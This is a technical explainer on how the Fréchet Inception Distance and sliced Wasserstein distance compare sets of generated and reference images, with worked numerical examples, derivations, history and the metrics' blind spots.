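# Fréchet Inception Distance and Sliced Wasserstein Distance: what they measure about generated image sets, and what they miss

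## Comparing two collections of images

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and the sliced Wasserstein distance (SWD) measure how different two collections of images are, and do not score individual images. Researchers use them mostly to evaluate image generators, which are programs that turn random numbers, and often a text prompt, into images. The *generated set* contains images from the model being tested, and the *reference set* contains the images they are compared with, usually photographs or other images made by people. For a model that draws beaches, the reference set might be 10,000 beach photographs and the generated set 10,000 images from the model.

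### Why not compare pixels

Subtracting a real image from a generated one, pixel by pixel, is a poor test because a generator makes new pictures, and its beach is not supposed to be a copy of any particular beach. Comparing each generated image with the nearest photograph in the reference set doesn't solve the problem, since a program that had simply stored those photographs would score perfectly. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) makes this point with a lookup table of training images, which produces convincing samples without having learned anything.

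Pixel distance is also a poor guide to what looks alike. Theis and his co-authors cropped a 28-by-28-pixel window from the corner of each of 50,000 small photographs, shifted the window diagonally by one to four pixels, and searched for each shifted crop's nearest neighbour among the unshifted ones. In the examples they print, a two-pixel shift was enough to make a different photograph the nearest neighbour, though the crop looked almost the same. Conversely, blurring an image changes its look a great deal but its pixel values rather little, as Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. *Variational Diffusion Auto-encoder* (2023) reproduces a starker example, in which a quite different photograph is closer to the original in pixel distance than an altered copy of the original is.

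Even a perfect measure of likeness between two pictures would miss faults in the collection as a whole. If a generator produced the same flawless beach 10,000 times, each picture would pass when inspected on its own, but the set would be useless because it has no variety. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator trains against a second network that tries to tell its output from real images, can fail this way. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) describes this as one of the main ways such training goes wrong.

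So the comparison has to be between *distributions*. A distribution describes how often each kind of picture appears, such as bright beaches, dim beaches, or beaches with people on them. Two sets match when each kind is about as common in one as in the other, even if individual pictures can't be paired across the sets.

### From pictures to lists of numbers

Counting kinds of picture requires describing each picture in numbers. A *feature extractor* is a fixed program, usually a pretrained neural network, that turns an image into a list of numbers called its *feature vector*. FID uses Inception-v3, a network trained to name the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It returns 2,048 numbers per image, few of which have a plain meaning.

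There is decent evidence that network features track human judgment better than pixels do. Zhang and his co-authors showed people a small patch of an image with two distorted versions of it and asked which version was closer to the original. Across a dataset of 484,000 judgments, distances between network features agreed with people far better than older formulas did. This held for several network designs, but not for untrained networks. The test used patches 64 pixels wide, so it supports using features to measure low-level similarity but doesn't show how well they describe whole images or sets of images. Similarity is also less definite than a single number suggests, because it depends on what one is looking for. The same paper gives the example of a red circle, which could be judged closer to a red square or to a blue circle.

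The example below uses a toy extractor that returns two numbers for each beach image, brightness and blueness, both on a scale from 0 to 10. Each set holds four images.

| Image | Reference set (brightness, blueness) | Generated set (brightness, blueness) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8, 6) | (8, 4) |
| 2 | (6, 4) | (6, 6) |
| 3 | (7, 7) | (7, 3) |
| 4 | (3, 3) | (3, 7) |

The *mean* of a set is the average of its feature vectors. Here it is (6, 5) for both sets, so on average the generated beaches are as bright and as blue as the real ones. Each feature also has the same spread in both sets, since both contain the same four brightness values and the same four blueness values.

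*Covariance* measures whether two features rise and fall together. To calculate it, we subtract each feature's mean from its value in each image, multiply the two differences, and average the products over the set. The reference set gives (2×1 + 0×(−1) + 1×2 + (−3)×(−2)) / 4 = 2.5, and the generated set gives −2.5. The brighter beaches are bluer in the photographs but greyer in the generated set, and only the covariance shows this difference. With 2,048 features, the covariances of all the pairs and the spread of each feature fill a 2,048 × 2,048 table called the covariance matrix.

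A *projection* reduces each data point to one number along a chosen direction. The simplest directions use only one feature, but most combine both. With weights of 0.6 for brightness and 0.8 for blueness, the first photograph becomes 0.6×8 + 0.8×6 = 9.6. The reference set becomes {9.6, 6.8, 9.8, 4.2} and the generated set {8.0, 8.4, 6.6, 7.4}. Projection does not require a feature extractor, because a small patch of pixels is already a list of numbers and a weighted sum of those numbers is a projection.

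### The cost of moving one set onto the other

What remains is a way to say how far apart two such sets of points are. The *Wasserstein distance* answers with a moving cost. Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, use the standard picture of two piles of dirt. Put a small heap of earth at each generated point, then carry the earth until it lies where the reference points are. There are many ways to do this, and most are wasteful. In one of their drawings a random assignment of heaps to destinations costs 2.8 in total and the best assignment costs 1.9. Only the best one counts. In symbols, for distributions μ and ν,

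$$W_p(\mu,\nu)=\Big(\min_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,\|x-y\|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where γ runs over all plans for carrying μ onto ν, and each plan specifies how much earth goes from x to y. With p = 1 the result is the average length of a move. With p = 2 the formula averages the squared lengths and takes the root at the end, so that one long move costs more than several short ones of the same total length.

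One advantage of this definition is that it assigns a small distance to sets whose values are close but not equal. If every generated beach has brightness 5.1 and every real one 5.0, the Wasserstein distance is 0.1. A measure based on overlap would put the two sets as far apart as possible, because they share no values.

When each point is a single number, sorting both lists and pairing them in order gives the optimal plan. The distance for p = 1 is then the average gap between paired numbers. For example, suppose three images have brightness {1, 3, 6} and three others have {2, 7, 2}. Sorted, the second list is {2, 2, 7}, so the pairs are 1 with 2, 3 with 2, and 6 with 7. Each gap is 1, so the distance is 1.

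Why is sorting enough? Because crossing two moves never saves anything. Send 1 to 7 and 6 to 2, and those two moves cost 6 + 4 = 10 where the sorted pairs cost 2. Any plan with a crossing can swap the two destinations and end up no more expensive, and when no crossings remain the plan is the sorted one. For lists of equal length n, with x₍ᵢ₎ the i-th smallest value in one and y₍ᵢ₎ the i-th smallest in the other,

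$$W_p^p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|x_{(i)}-y_{(i)}\big|^p .$$

Lists of unequal length can be compared the same way by matching values of the same relative rank, such as median with median. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) finds this rule, which is older than its current name, in a 1957 paper by the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, the F in FID.

Comparing the beaches along a single direction can reveal or miss the difference between the two sets, depending on the direction. Projected onto brightness alone, both sets become {3, 6, 7, 8}, so the distance is 0. The distance is also 0 for blueness alone. Along the mixed direction, the sorted lists are {4.2, 6.8, 9.6, 9.8} and {6.6, 7.4, 8.0, 8.4}. The gaps are 2.4, 0.6, 1.6 and 1.4, and the distance is their mean, 1.5. SWD averages over many directions for this reason.

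In more than one dimension, there is no order to sort by. According to Bischoff and colleagues, finding the best assignment exactly takes time that grows with the cube of the number of points, while sorting takes little more than proportional time. Haouchat, Ducotterd and colleagues (2026) also note in *MSW* that a direct estimate on whole images needs a number of images that grows exponentially with the number of pixels, which is more than anyone has. FID and SWD work around these problems in different ways. FID replaces each set of feature vectors with a Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution that a mean and a covariance fully determine, because the distance between two Gaussians has a closed formula. SWD keeps the data as they are and compares only one-dimensional projections.

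### Style, texture, structure and content

People who discuss these scores want to know what kind of difference a number reflects, but the terms for these differences are ambiguous, so four of them need precise definitions.

*Style* is the manner of depiction that a collection shares, such as its medium, palette, line and typical composition. *Texture* is the local statistics of an image, such as grain, edges and colour variation, regardless of where they occur. *Structure* is the arrangement of parts and objects, and *content* is what the image depicts. In a set of watercolour paintings of foxes, the thin washes and muted oranges are style, the speckle of the paper and the soft edges of the paint are texture, the position of the tail at the opposite end from the head is structure, and the fox is content. Cutting one of the paintings into tiles and shuffling them destroys the structure but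 preserves most of the texture. Redrawing the original painting in ink with the same pose preserves the content and structure but changes the style and texture.

The terms style, texture, structure and content overlap in ordinary use, and defining them doesn't entirely prevent this. Brushwork is both style and texture. Composition counts as style when it is common across a whole collection and as structure in any one picture. A fox with five legs has a structural fault, but many people would call it a fault of content. The technical literature is also inconsistent. Haouchat et al. pool measurements from every position in an image and describe the result as local statistics without a record of where they occur, which is texture in the sense above. Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017), in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, use "local image structure"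 to mean much the same thing. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) uses only two terms, semantic content and appearance, and puts texture and sharpness under appearance.

### The Inception Score, FID and patch SWD

The score that FID displaced had no reference set. Salimans and his co-authors had been paying online workers to tell generated images from real ones, and found that the results shifted with the set-up of the task and the workers' motivation. Workers who got feedback on their mistakes became much harsher judges. As an automatic substitute they proposed the Inception Score. It runs an Inception classifier on every generated image and rewards two things: a confident label for each image, on the theory that a picture of something definite is easy to name, and a wide variety of labels across the set. The formula is

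$$\exp\big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y))\big),$$

where p(y | x) is the classifier's spread of probability over labels for image x, p(y) is the average of those spreads over the whole set, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the first departs from the second. With ten possible labels, a set in which every image gets one certain label and all ten labels are equally common scores 10, the maximum. A set in which every image gets the same label scores 1. Higher is better, unlike with FID and SWD. The weakness is easy to see: ten good pictures, one per label, copied a thousand times each, also score 10.

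The Inception Score dates from 2016. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, objected that it doesn't use real images, and introduced FID, which compares the mean and covariance of Inception features in the two sets. They damaged photographs of celebrities' faces in six ways, including noise, blur and black rectangles. FID rose steadily with the damage, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or even improved. Karras and colleagues posted their paper on progressive GANs, which learn to generate small images before larger ones, in October 2017 and published it in 2018. It included *patch SWD*, a version of SWD for small pixel patches at several image scales. They argued that existing metrics detected a wholesale loss of variety but missed smaller losses of variety in colour or texture. FID became more widely used, and Yang, Geng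 and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, still call it the dominant metric for image generation.

FID is a single number, zero or above, with no fixed upper limit. Patch SWD gives one number per image scale, plus their average. On both metrics, a lower number means the generated set is closer to the reference set. In the paper by Heusel and his co-authors, the FID of the face generators ranges from 500, early in training, down to 3. Karras and his co-authors multiply all their patch SWD numbers by 1,000 for legibility. On faces at 128 by 128 pixels, their average fell from 9.28 for the method they started from to 2.96 for their finished one. An FID of 3 and a patch SWD of 3 are not comparable, because the two metrics use unrelated scales.

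## Fréchet Inception Distance step by step

FID summarizes each set of images as a mean and a covariance, then measures the distance between the two summaries. Most of the computation goes into producing the summaries, and the comparison is a one-line formula.

### From images to two Gaussians

Inception-v3 takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, so the software first resizes every picture to that size. Different resizing methods produce slightly different pixels and therefore different scores.

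The network then processes the image layer by layer. Near the end it produces an 8-by-8 grid, with 2,048 numbers at each position that measure how strongly the image shows various visual patterns there. The last pooling layer averages each of these numbers over the grid, and the 2,048 averages are the feature vector. A classifier would then turn this vector into a label such as "seashore". FID uses the vector itself, so it can still distinguish two images that have the same label but quite different feature vectors, which the Inception Score can't do.

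The name "Inception-v3" doesn't fully identify the network because it doesn't specify the trained weights. The original FID code uses weights from December 2015, while the PyTorch framework offers a different set from March 2016. The PyTorch version of the code, mseitzer's *pytorch-fid*, therefore supplies a converted copy of the older weights.

The next step is to compute the mean and covariance matrix of each set. Because the matrix is symmetric, these statistics contain about 2.1 million distinct numbers, regardless of the set's size. Heusel and colleagues used the whole training set as their reference and generated 50,000 images to compare with it. Samples have to be large because small ones raise the score.

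The rest of the calculation uses only the feature means and covariances, so anyone who has these statistics for a reference set can compute FID against it without having its images.

### The formula and a worked example

Write μ for a mean and Σ for a covariance matrix, with r for the reference set and g for the generated set. Then

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

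The first term takes the difference between the two means in each feature, squares it, and adds up the squares. It grows when the average generated image differs from the average real one.

The second term compares the spread of the two sets. The trace, Tr, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. In a covariance matrix, these entries are the variances of the individual features (the average squared deviations from their means), so Tr Σ_r is the total spread of the reference set. The exponent ½ denotes a matrix square root, the matrix that gives Σ_rΣ_g when multiplied by itself. The formula subtracts twice the trace of this root, which is large when the two sets spread out in the same directions. If both covariance matrices equal Σ, the root is also Σ, the second term becomes Tr(Σ + Σ − 2Σ) = 0, and only the shift in the mean remains.

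In an example with just two features, the reference set has mean (0, 0) and covariance diag(1, 4), so the features are uncorrelated and have variances 1 and 4. The generated set has mean (1, 0) and covariance diag(1, 1). The means contribute (0 − 1)² + (0 − 0)² = 1. The product of the covariances is diag(1, 4), its square root is diag(1, 2), and the trace of that root is 3. The covariance term is therefore (1 + 4) + (1 + 1) − 2×3 = 1, and the total is 2.

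Since both matrices are diagonal, the second term also splits by feature, into squared differences between standard deviations:

| Feature | Shift in the average | Change in spread | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0 − 1)² = 1 | (1 − 1)² = 0 | 1 |
| Second | (0 − 0)² = 0 | (2 − 1)² = 1 | 1 |

If the features were brightness and blueness, the generated images would be too bright on average and vary too little in blueness. You couldn't identify these errors from the total of 2, because a generator with perfect spread and an error of 1.41 in average brightness would get the same score.

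The two sets of four beaches compared earlier have the same averages and the same individual spreads. In both sets brightness has variance 3.5 and blueness 2.5, but their covariance is 2.5 in the photographs and −2.5 in the generated images. The total spreads of the two sets add up to 12. The product of the two covariance matrices has trace 6 and determinant 6.25. For a 2×2 matrix of this kind, the trace of the square root is √(trace + 2√determinant), which here is √11, or about 3.32. The distance is 12 − 2√11 ≈ 5.37, and all of it comes from the reversed correlation.

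Real scores can also be split by direction. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, compared images from the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 with photographs from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes. The FID was 14.6, and a single direction in the 2,048-dimensional space accounted for 24% of it. That direction ran roughly from cluttered scenes to pictures of one simple subject, and the generated images were on average too far toward the simple end. A second direction, a mixture of brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor setting, accounted for 3.8%. The averages matched along this direction, but the generated images had only 0.56 times the variance of the photographs. Along a third direction, related to food, the generated images had slightly too much variance.

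The names of these directions are approximate. Lee and Kim named the first two by fitting them to concepts from CLIP, a network that relates images to text. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the fit reached 0.74 for the first direction and 0.49 for the second. About 70% of the score lay outside the top three directions.

### Where the formula comes from

The formula is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians, that is, the lowest average squared length of a move that turns one into the other. With a single feature the derivation is short. Let X be a value from the reference distribution and Y the value that some transport plan pairs it with. Let a and a′ be the two means, σ and σ′ the standard deviations, and r the correlation between X and Y under the plan. Expanding the square gives

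$$\mathbb{E}(X-Y)^2=(a-a')^2+\sigma^2+\sigma'^2-2\sigma\sigma' r.$$

Only r depends on the plan, so the plan with the highest correlation gives the smallest mean squared distance. Two Gaussians on a line differ only by a shift and a stretch, so a plan can send each point to the one that is the same number of standard deviations above or below the other mean. This makes r equal to 1, and the mean squared distance is then (a − a′)² + (σ − σ′)², the sum in each row of the table. Wu finds this argument in Fréchet's 1957 paper too.

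With many features, the same expansion leaves one unknown, the matrix Ψ of covariances between the features of X and those of its partner Y. The optimal plan makes the trace of Ψ as large as possible, provided that X and Y together still have a valid covariance matrix, one in which no weighted sum of features has negative variance. Olkin and Pukelsheim (1982), in *The Distance between Two Random Vectors with Given Dispersion Matrices*, showed that the maximum is the trace of the matrix square root in the FID formula. Dowson and Landau (1982), in *The Fréchet distance between multivariate normal distributions*, published the full formula the same year and showed that the square root of its covariance term is a proper distance between covariance matrices. New proofs still appear, such as the short one by Alfonsi and Jourdain (2025), in *Quadratic Wasserstein distance between Gaussian laws revisited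 with correlation*.

In the two-feature example, the best plan moves each reference point (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + 1, x₂/2). Every point moves one unit along the first axis, for a squared distance of 1. Along the second axis, each point moves halfway to zero. Since x₂ has variance 4, the average squared distance along that axis is 4/4 = 1, and the total is again 2.

FID is the square of the Fréchet distance. If the only error is a shift in the mean, doubling the shift quadruples the score. When FID falls from 20 to 10, the underlying distance falls by only about 29%.

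### A proxy for the full distance

Inception features can't follow a Gaussian distribution exactly, because each feature is an average of responses that are never negative, while a Gaussian variable can take any value, positive or negative.

Two distributions are identical when they agree on the average of every function in a rich enough family, and polynomials of the features form such a family. Heusel and colleagues could not check every polynomial, so they kept only those of first and second degree, which amounts to comparing means and covariances. They chose the Gaussian because it has the greatest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, which roughly means that it adds the fewest further assumptions. *MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the simplification to the amount of computation a direct Wasserstein distance requires.

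According to Wu, Gelbrich published a result in 1990 that the Gaussian formula never exceeds the true squared distance between two distributions with the given means and covariances. We can check this by hand for the beaches. The best assignment sends (8, 6) to (8, 4), (6, 4) to (7, 3), (7, 7) to (6, 6) and (3, 3) to (3, 7). The squared lengths are 4, 2, 2 and 16, so the true squared distance is their average, 6, compared with 5.37 from the formula.

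The two values agree when both distributions have the same basic shape and differ only in position and in how they are stretched, as when both are Gaussian or both are uniform over ellipsoids. Otherwise the gap can be large, and very different distributions can have the same mean and covariance and therefore an FID of zero. Leaving sampling error aside, a high FID means that the two sets of features differ, but a low FID means only that their means and covariances are close.

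### The other Fréchet distance

Readers who look up "Fréchet distance" may find a different concept, the distance between two curves, which comes from Fréchet's 1906 doctoral thesis. It is usually illustrated with a person walking along one curve and a dog along the other. Both can vary their speed but neither can turn back, and the distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets them finish. In the 1990s, Alt and Godau found an efficient way to compute it for curves made of straight segments.

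FID takes its name from the 1957 paper on probability distributions and doesn't involve curves. The distance between curves can be zero when the distance between distributions is not, as an example of Wu's shows. The example compares numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 with their square roots. Both collections, read from smallest to largest, run from 0 to 1 without a break, so the walker and the dog can stay side by side the whole way and the curve distance is zero. But the square roots crowd toward 1, so turning one distribution into the other means moving the numbers by an average of 1/6.

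The distance between distributions carries Fréchet's name partly because of which papers were cited. Kantorovich, Gini, Dall'Aglio, Mallows and Vasershtein all worked on versions of it, and "Wasserstein" is another spelling of Vasershtein's name. Dowson and Landau used Fréchet's name, and Heusel and colleagues took both the formula and the name from that line of work. They noted that "Wasserstein-2" was an alternative, so "Wasserstein Inception Distance" would have been just as accurate.

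### The test on damaged photographs

Heusel and colleagues used celebrity photographs from the CelebA collection for their damage test. They computed the reference statistics from all the images in the collection and made the damaged sets from 50,000 images drawn at random. Each kind of damage had four levels, the first being no damage.

| Disturbance | What it does | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Blends the image with random noise | 0, 25, 50, 75% noise |
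| Gaussian blur | Smooths the image with a kernel of growing width | 0, 1, 2, 4 |
| Black rectangles | Covers parts of the image with five rectangles | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 of image size |
| Swirl | Twists the image around its centre | Strength 0, 1, 2, 4 |
| Salt and pepper | Turns random pixels black or white | 0, 10, 20, 30% of pixels |
| Contamination | Replaces faces with ImageNet photographs | 0, 25, 50, 75% of images |

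FID rises steadily under all six, which is decent evidence that it responds in the right direction to quite different kinds of damage, at least when the damage is heavy.

The paper goes further and describes FID as consistent with human judgment, but the experiment can't establish this because nobody rated the images. The "correct" order came from the strength setting. People would surely agree that a heavily blurred face is worse than a slightly blurred one, but evaluating generators requires comparing different faults, such as mild blur in one model's images and distorted shapes in another's, and nobody judged those comparisons. In the contamination test, the individual pictures don't get worse at all. An ImageNet photograph of a dog is a good photograph that doesn't belong in a collection of faces.

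The same test is also slightly biased against the Inception Score, because that score is based on ImageNet labels and should improve when ImageNet photographs replace faces.

Heusel and colleagues printed sample faces at seven FIDs between 500 and 3, so readers can judge the images for themselves. But the gaps between those FIDs are far larger than the differences of a few tenths that current papers report.

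FID is less reliable at ranking levels of disturbance when the steps between them are smaller. Berthet and colleagues ran a similar test on ImageNet pictures 64 pixels wide, adding light blur, faint squares, or celebrity faces mixed in at 1% to 10%. They repeated each test 512 times and counted how often each metric failed to rank all the levels correctly. With 5,000 or more images per set, FID failed more often than two alternative metrics on all three kinds of disturbance.

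There is also some direct evidence that FID conflicts with what people prefer. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion make an image by removing noise in steps, and more steps reduce the numerical error. Lee and Kim report that extra steps raised the model's average score on ImageReward, a network trained to predict human preferences, but worsened its FID against COCO. Two thirds of the increase in FID lay along the direction from cluttered to simple scenes, as the images moved further from COCO's busy snapshots. ImageReward is only a stand-in for human raters, but a preference for clean, simple pictures would not be surprising, and FID counts any such departure from the reference set as an error.

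### How FID became the standard

FID had obvious advantages in 2017 that may explain why it caught on, though this is hard to prove. *APEX* (2026) notes that FID, unlike the Inception Score, took account of the dataset that the model is supposed to imitate. It still gave a single number, which took little computation once the features were available.

FID was also easy to adopt. bioinf-jku's *TTUR*, the code repository of the group that introduced FID, included precomputed statistics for CelebA, CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), LSUN bedrooms, SVHN (house numbers), and ImageNet. A researcher with a new generator only had to produce images and run the script. Others then adapted the code. The notes to *pytorch-fid 0.3.0* report a difference of only 0.08 from the original on LSUN images, but still recommend the official version for exact comparability because the two versions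 resize images differently.

Habit probably explains much of FID's continued use after that. To rank a new model against earlier ones, researchers have to report the same metric. *AdvFD* (2026) lists well-known image-generation papers from 2018 to 2026 that used Fréchet-based distances, across several generations of model design. FID also steered development from the start, as Heusel and colleagues stopped training their image generators when the score no longer improved. Lee and Kim argue that researchers let such a metric define progress, as well as record it, when they use it to choose architectures and settings.

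### Scores on different reference sets

FID is not a common scale for all datasets, though the ready-made statistics may encourage people to treat it as one. With the training method in Heusel and colleagues' paper, an older GAN design called DCGAN scored 36.9 on CIFAR-10 and 57.5 on LSUN bedrooms. Another design, WGAN-GP, trained the same way, scored 24.8 and 9.5. DCGAN's scores make bedrooms look like the harder dataset, but WGAN-GP's make them look much easier, so no fixed conversion between the two datasets could fit both.

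The formula is part of the reason. Suppose a generator gets every average right but shrinks every deviation from the average by 10%. The mean term is zero, and the covariance term is 0.01 × Tr Σ_r, or 1% of the reference set's total variance. The same proportional error therefore gives an FID of 1 against a fairly uniform collection with a total variance of 100, and an FID of 4 against a more varied one with a total variance of 400.

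Real photographs get a different FID on each dataset, and without that value an FID of 5 is difficult to interpret. On ImageNet, Yang and colleagues found that real photographs from the validation set score 1.68 against the training set. Many recent generators score around 1.5 or less, although people can still tell their images from real ones. "FID on ImageNet" is also ambiguous, since the original repository offers one file of statistics for the training images and another for the validation images.

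## Sliced Wasserstein Distance and its versions

Unlike FID, SWD fits no Gaussians. It compares sorted projections of the two sets and averages the results over many directions.

### The calculation

A direction is a list of weights whose squares add up to 1, such as the 0.6 and 0.8 that served for the beaches. The fixed length matters because doubling all the weights would double every gap. Given two sets of n points with d numbers each, a program takes these steps:

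1. Draw L directions at random, with every direction equally likely.
2. Project every point onto each direction, which leaves one number per point.
3. Sort the n numbers from each set.
4. Pair the sorted lists by rank and average the gaps, or the gaps raised to a power p.
5. Average the results over the L directions.

In symbols,

$$\mathrm{SW}_p^p(\mu,\nu)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[W_p^p(\theta^\top\mu,\theta^\top\nu)\big]\approx\frac{1}{Ln}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|x^{(l)}_{(i)}-y^{(l)}_{(i)}\big|^p,$$

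where θ is a random direction, θᵀμ is the distribution of the projected values, and the numbers on the right are the i-th smallest values of each set along direction l. Heitz, Vanhoey and colleagues (2020), in *A Sliced Wasserstein Loss for Neural Texture Synthesis*, fit the whole procedure into about ten lines of code.

*An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (Nguyen, 2025) traces the sliced Wasserstein distance to a 2011 computer graphics paper on mixing textures by Rabin, Peyré, Delon and Bernot. Bonneel, Rabin, Peyré and Pfister developed it further in 2015. Heitz and colleagues find the same idea in an older algorithm by Pitié and co-authors, which transfers colours between pictures by repeatedly matching two distributions along random directions.

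### Why one or two directions are not enough

Let A = {(0, 0), (2, 2)} and B = {(0, 2), (2, 0)}, the two pairs of opposite corners of a square. If the coordinates were brightness and blueness, A would hold a dim grey image and a bright blue one, and B a dim blue image and a bright grey one. Along either axis, both sets become {0, 2}, so the distance is 0. The difference appears as the direction turns towards the diagonal:

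| Angle from the horizontal | A projected | B projected | Gap in each pair | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 15° | 0, 2.45 | 0.52, 1.93 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| 30° | 0, 2.73 | 1, 1.73 | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 0, 2.83 | 1.41, 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |

The squared gap averages 2 − 4/π, or about 0.73, over all angles. A single random direction could give anything from 0 to 2, with a standard deviation of 0.62. The standard deviation of the average falls to 0.06 with 100 directions and to 0.006 with 10,000. Haouchat and colleagues note that this error shrinks with the square root of the number of directions, regardless of the data's dimension.

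The problem illustrated by the corners of the square also occurs in practice. Heitz and colleagues describe an earlier texture synthesis method that compared the histogram of each network feature separately, which amounts to using only the axes. It needed a second term to account for how the features vary together, and the two terms had to be balanced by hand. Using random directions accounts for both the individual histograms and how the features vary together in a single term.

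### What all the directions determine

By the Cramér–Wold theorem, two distributions are identical if their projections match along every direction. The exact SWD, which averages over all directions, is therefore zero only when the distributions are equal. FID does not guarantee this. Haouchat and colleagues compare the projections to tomography, in which a scanner reconstructs the inside of a body from views at many angles.

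A program can't project onto every direction, but if two finite sets differ, a randomly drawn direction will practically never be one where their projections are identical. For the square, the projections are identical only along the two axes. The practical difficulty is that the difference may be tiny along nearly all directions.

This dilution has a simple bound. Take the best plan for moving one set onto the other in the full space, and project each of its moves onto a random direction. The squared weights of the direction add up to 1 and each coordinate gets an equal share on average, so a move of length m has an average squared length of m²/d after projection. The projected plan may not be the best one for the projected points, but it can't beat the best one. Therefore

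$$\mathrm{SW}_2\le\frac{W_2}{\sqrt d}.$$

In the square, every corner has to move the length of one side, so W₂ is 2 and the bound W₂/√d is 1.41. The actual SW₂ is √0.73, or 0.85. The divisor √d is about 12 for a small colour patch of 147 values, 45 for an Inception feature vector, and 443 for a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels.

Projecting onto a random direction mixes a difference in one feature with the variation in all the others, so multiplying the distance by a constant doesn't make that difference easier to detect. Suppose each of 2,048 independent features has a standard deviation of 1, and the generated images differ from the real ones only in the average of one feature, which is shifted by 1. Along a typical random direction, both projected sets still have a standard deviation of 1, but their averages differ by only about 0.02. Chance produces a difference of about that size between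 two sets of 5,000 images from the same source.

Most versions of SWD are attempts to choose better data points or better directions:

| Version | One data point | Numbers per point | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image SWD | An image | 196,608 at 256 × 256 pixels | Random |
| Convolutional SWD | An image | 196,608 at 256 × 256 pixels | Random, built from small kernels |
| Patch SWD | A 7 × 7 colour patch | 147 | 512 random ones |
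| MIND | An Inception feature vector | 2,048 | 100 to 1,000 random ones |
| APEX-CLIP and APEX-DINO | A CLIP or DINOv2 feature vector | 768 or 3,072 | 512 random ones |
| MSW | A 5 × 5 colour patch | 75 | 72 fixed ones per scale |

### Whole images and convolutional SWD

The most direct version treats each image as a point by listing all its pixel values in one long vector. Nguyen and Ho (2022), in *Revisiting Sliced Wasserstein on Images*, object that this discards the spatial layout. Scrambling the pixels of every image in both sets with the same fixed permutation would indeed leave the exact SWD unchanged, because the permutation only reorders the weights of each projection direction, and every reordering is equally likely to be drawn.

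Storing the directions also takes a lot of memory. Each direction needs as many weights as the image has pixel values, so 1,000 directions for 256×256 colour images require nearly 200 million weights. Many of those directions may also be of little use. Nguyen and Ho cite earlier experiments in which some random projections mapped both sets to values close to zero, leaving almost no difference to measure.

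Their alternative, convolutional SWD, builds each direction from a series of *kernels*, which are grids of random weights. Sliding a kernel over the image and taking a weighted sum at each position produces a smaller image. Further kernels shrink that image to a single number. The paper describes three designs. The first uses large kernels that halve the image at each step. The second moves a 2 × 2 kernel two pixels at a time, and the third spreads the weights of a 2 × 2 kernel apart so that it covers a larger area.

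For a 32×32 colour image, the design with two-pixel steps needs 29 weights, compared with 3,072 for an ordinary direction. The final number is still a weighted sum of all the pixels, but each pixel's weight is a product of kernel weights, so the weights form a pattern across the image. This has a theoretical drawback, because the Cramér–Wold theorem covers the set of all directions and doesn't automatically extend to this much narrower family.

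Nguyen and Ho report that convolutional SWD gives almost the same distances between classes of handwritten digits as ordinary SWD, while using much less memory. Image generators trained with it also produced better results than those trained with ordinary SWD. This is good evidence for using it in training, but it may not be a sensitive test of finished images. In experiments by Haouchat and colleagues, it failed to detect most faint noise and blur.

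### Patch SWD

Karras and colleagues compare small patches instead of the long rows of pixels. They first turn each image into a *Laplacian pyramid*, a stack of levels at different resolutions. The bottom level is the image shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. Each level above it doubles the resolution and stores only the detail missing from an enlarged version of the level below. Each of these upper levels therefore isolates detail of a particular size, from broad shapes to fine grain. A 128-pixel image has four levels, and a 1,024-pixel image has seven.

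They draw 16,384 images at random and take 128 patches per image from each level, giving 2,097,152 patches per level for each set. A patch is 7 by 7 pixels with three colour values each, or 147 numbers. They normalize the patches by the mean and standard deviation of each colour channel, then compute a separate SWD for each level, using 512 random projections. Since normalization removes each set's average and spread, a tint or change of contrast that affected all the generated images equally would have little effect on the SWD.

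The patch always has the same size in pixels, so it spans 44% of the image's width at the 16-pixel level but only 5% at the 128-pixel level. Karras and colleagues therefore interpret the coarse score as a measure of large-scale structure and the finest as a measure of pixel-level attributes, such as noise and edge sharpness. Even the coarse patches don't record their position in the picture, so "large-scale structure" means large shapes and their immediate surroundings, not the layout of the whole image.

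The separate scores can disagree. The following are from their experiments on celebrity faces, with all values multiplied by 1,000:

| Training set-up | 128 px | 64 px | 32 px | 16 px | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting method | 12.99 | 7.79 | 7.62 | 8.73 | 9.28 |
| Progressive growing with revised settings | 9.20 | 6.53 | 4.71 | 11.84 | 8.07 |
| The same, plus a batch-variety signal | 13.94 | 5.67 | 2.82 | 5.71 | 7.04 |
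| Finished method | 2.42 | 2.17 | 2.24 | 4.99 | 2.96 |

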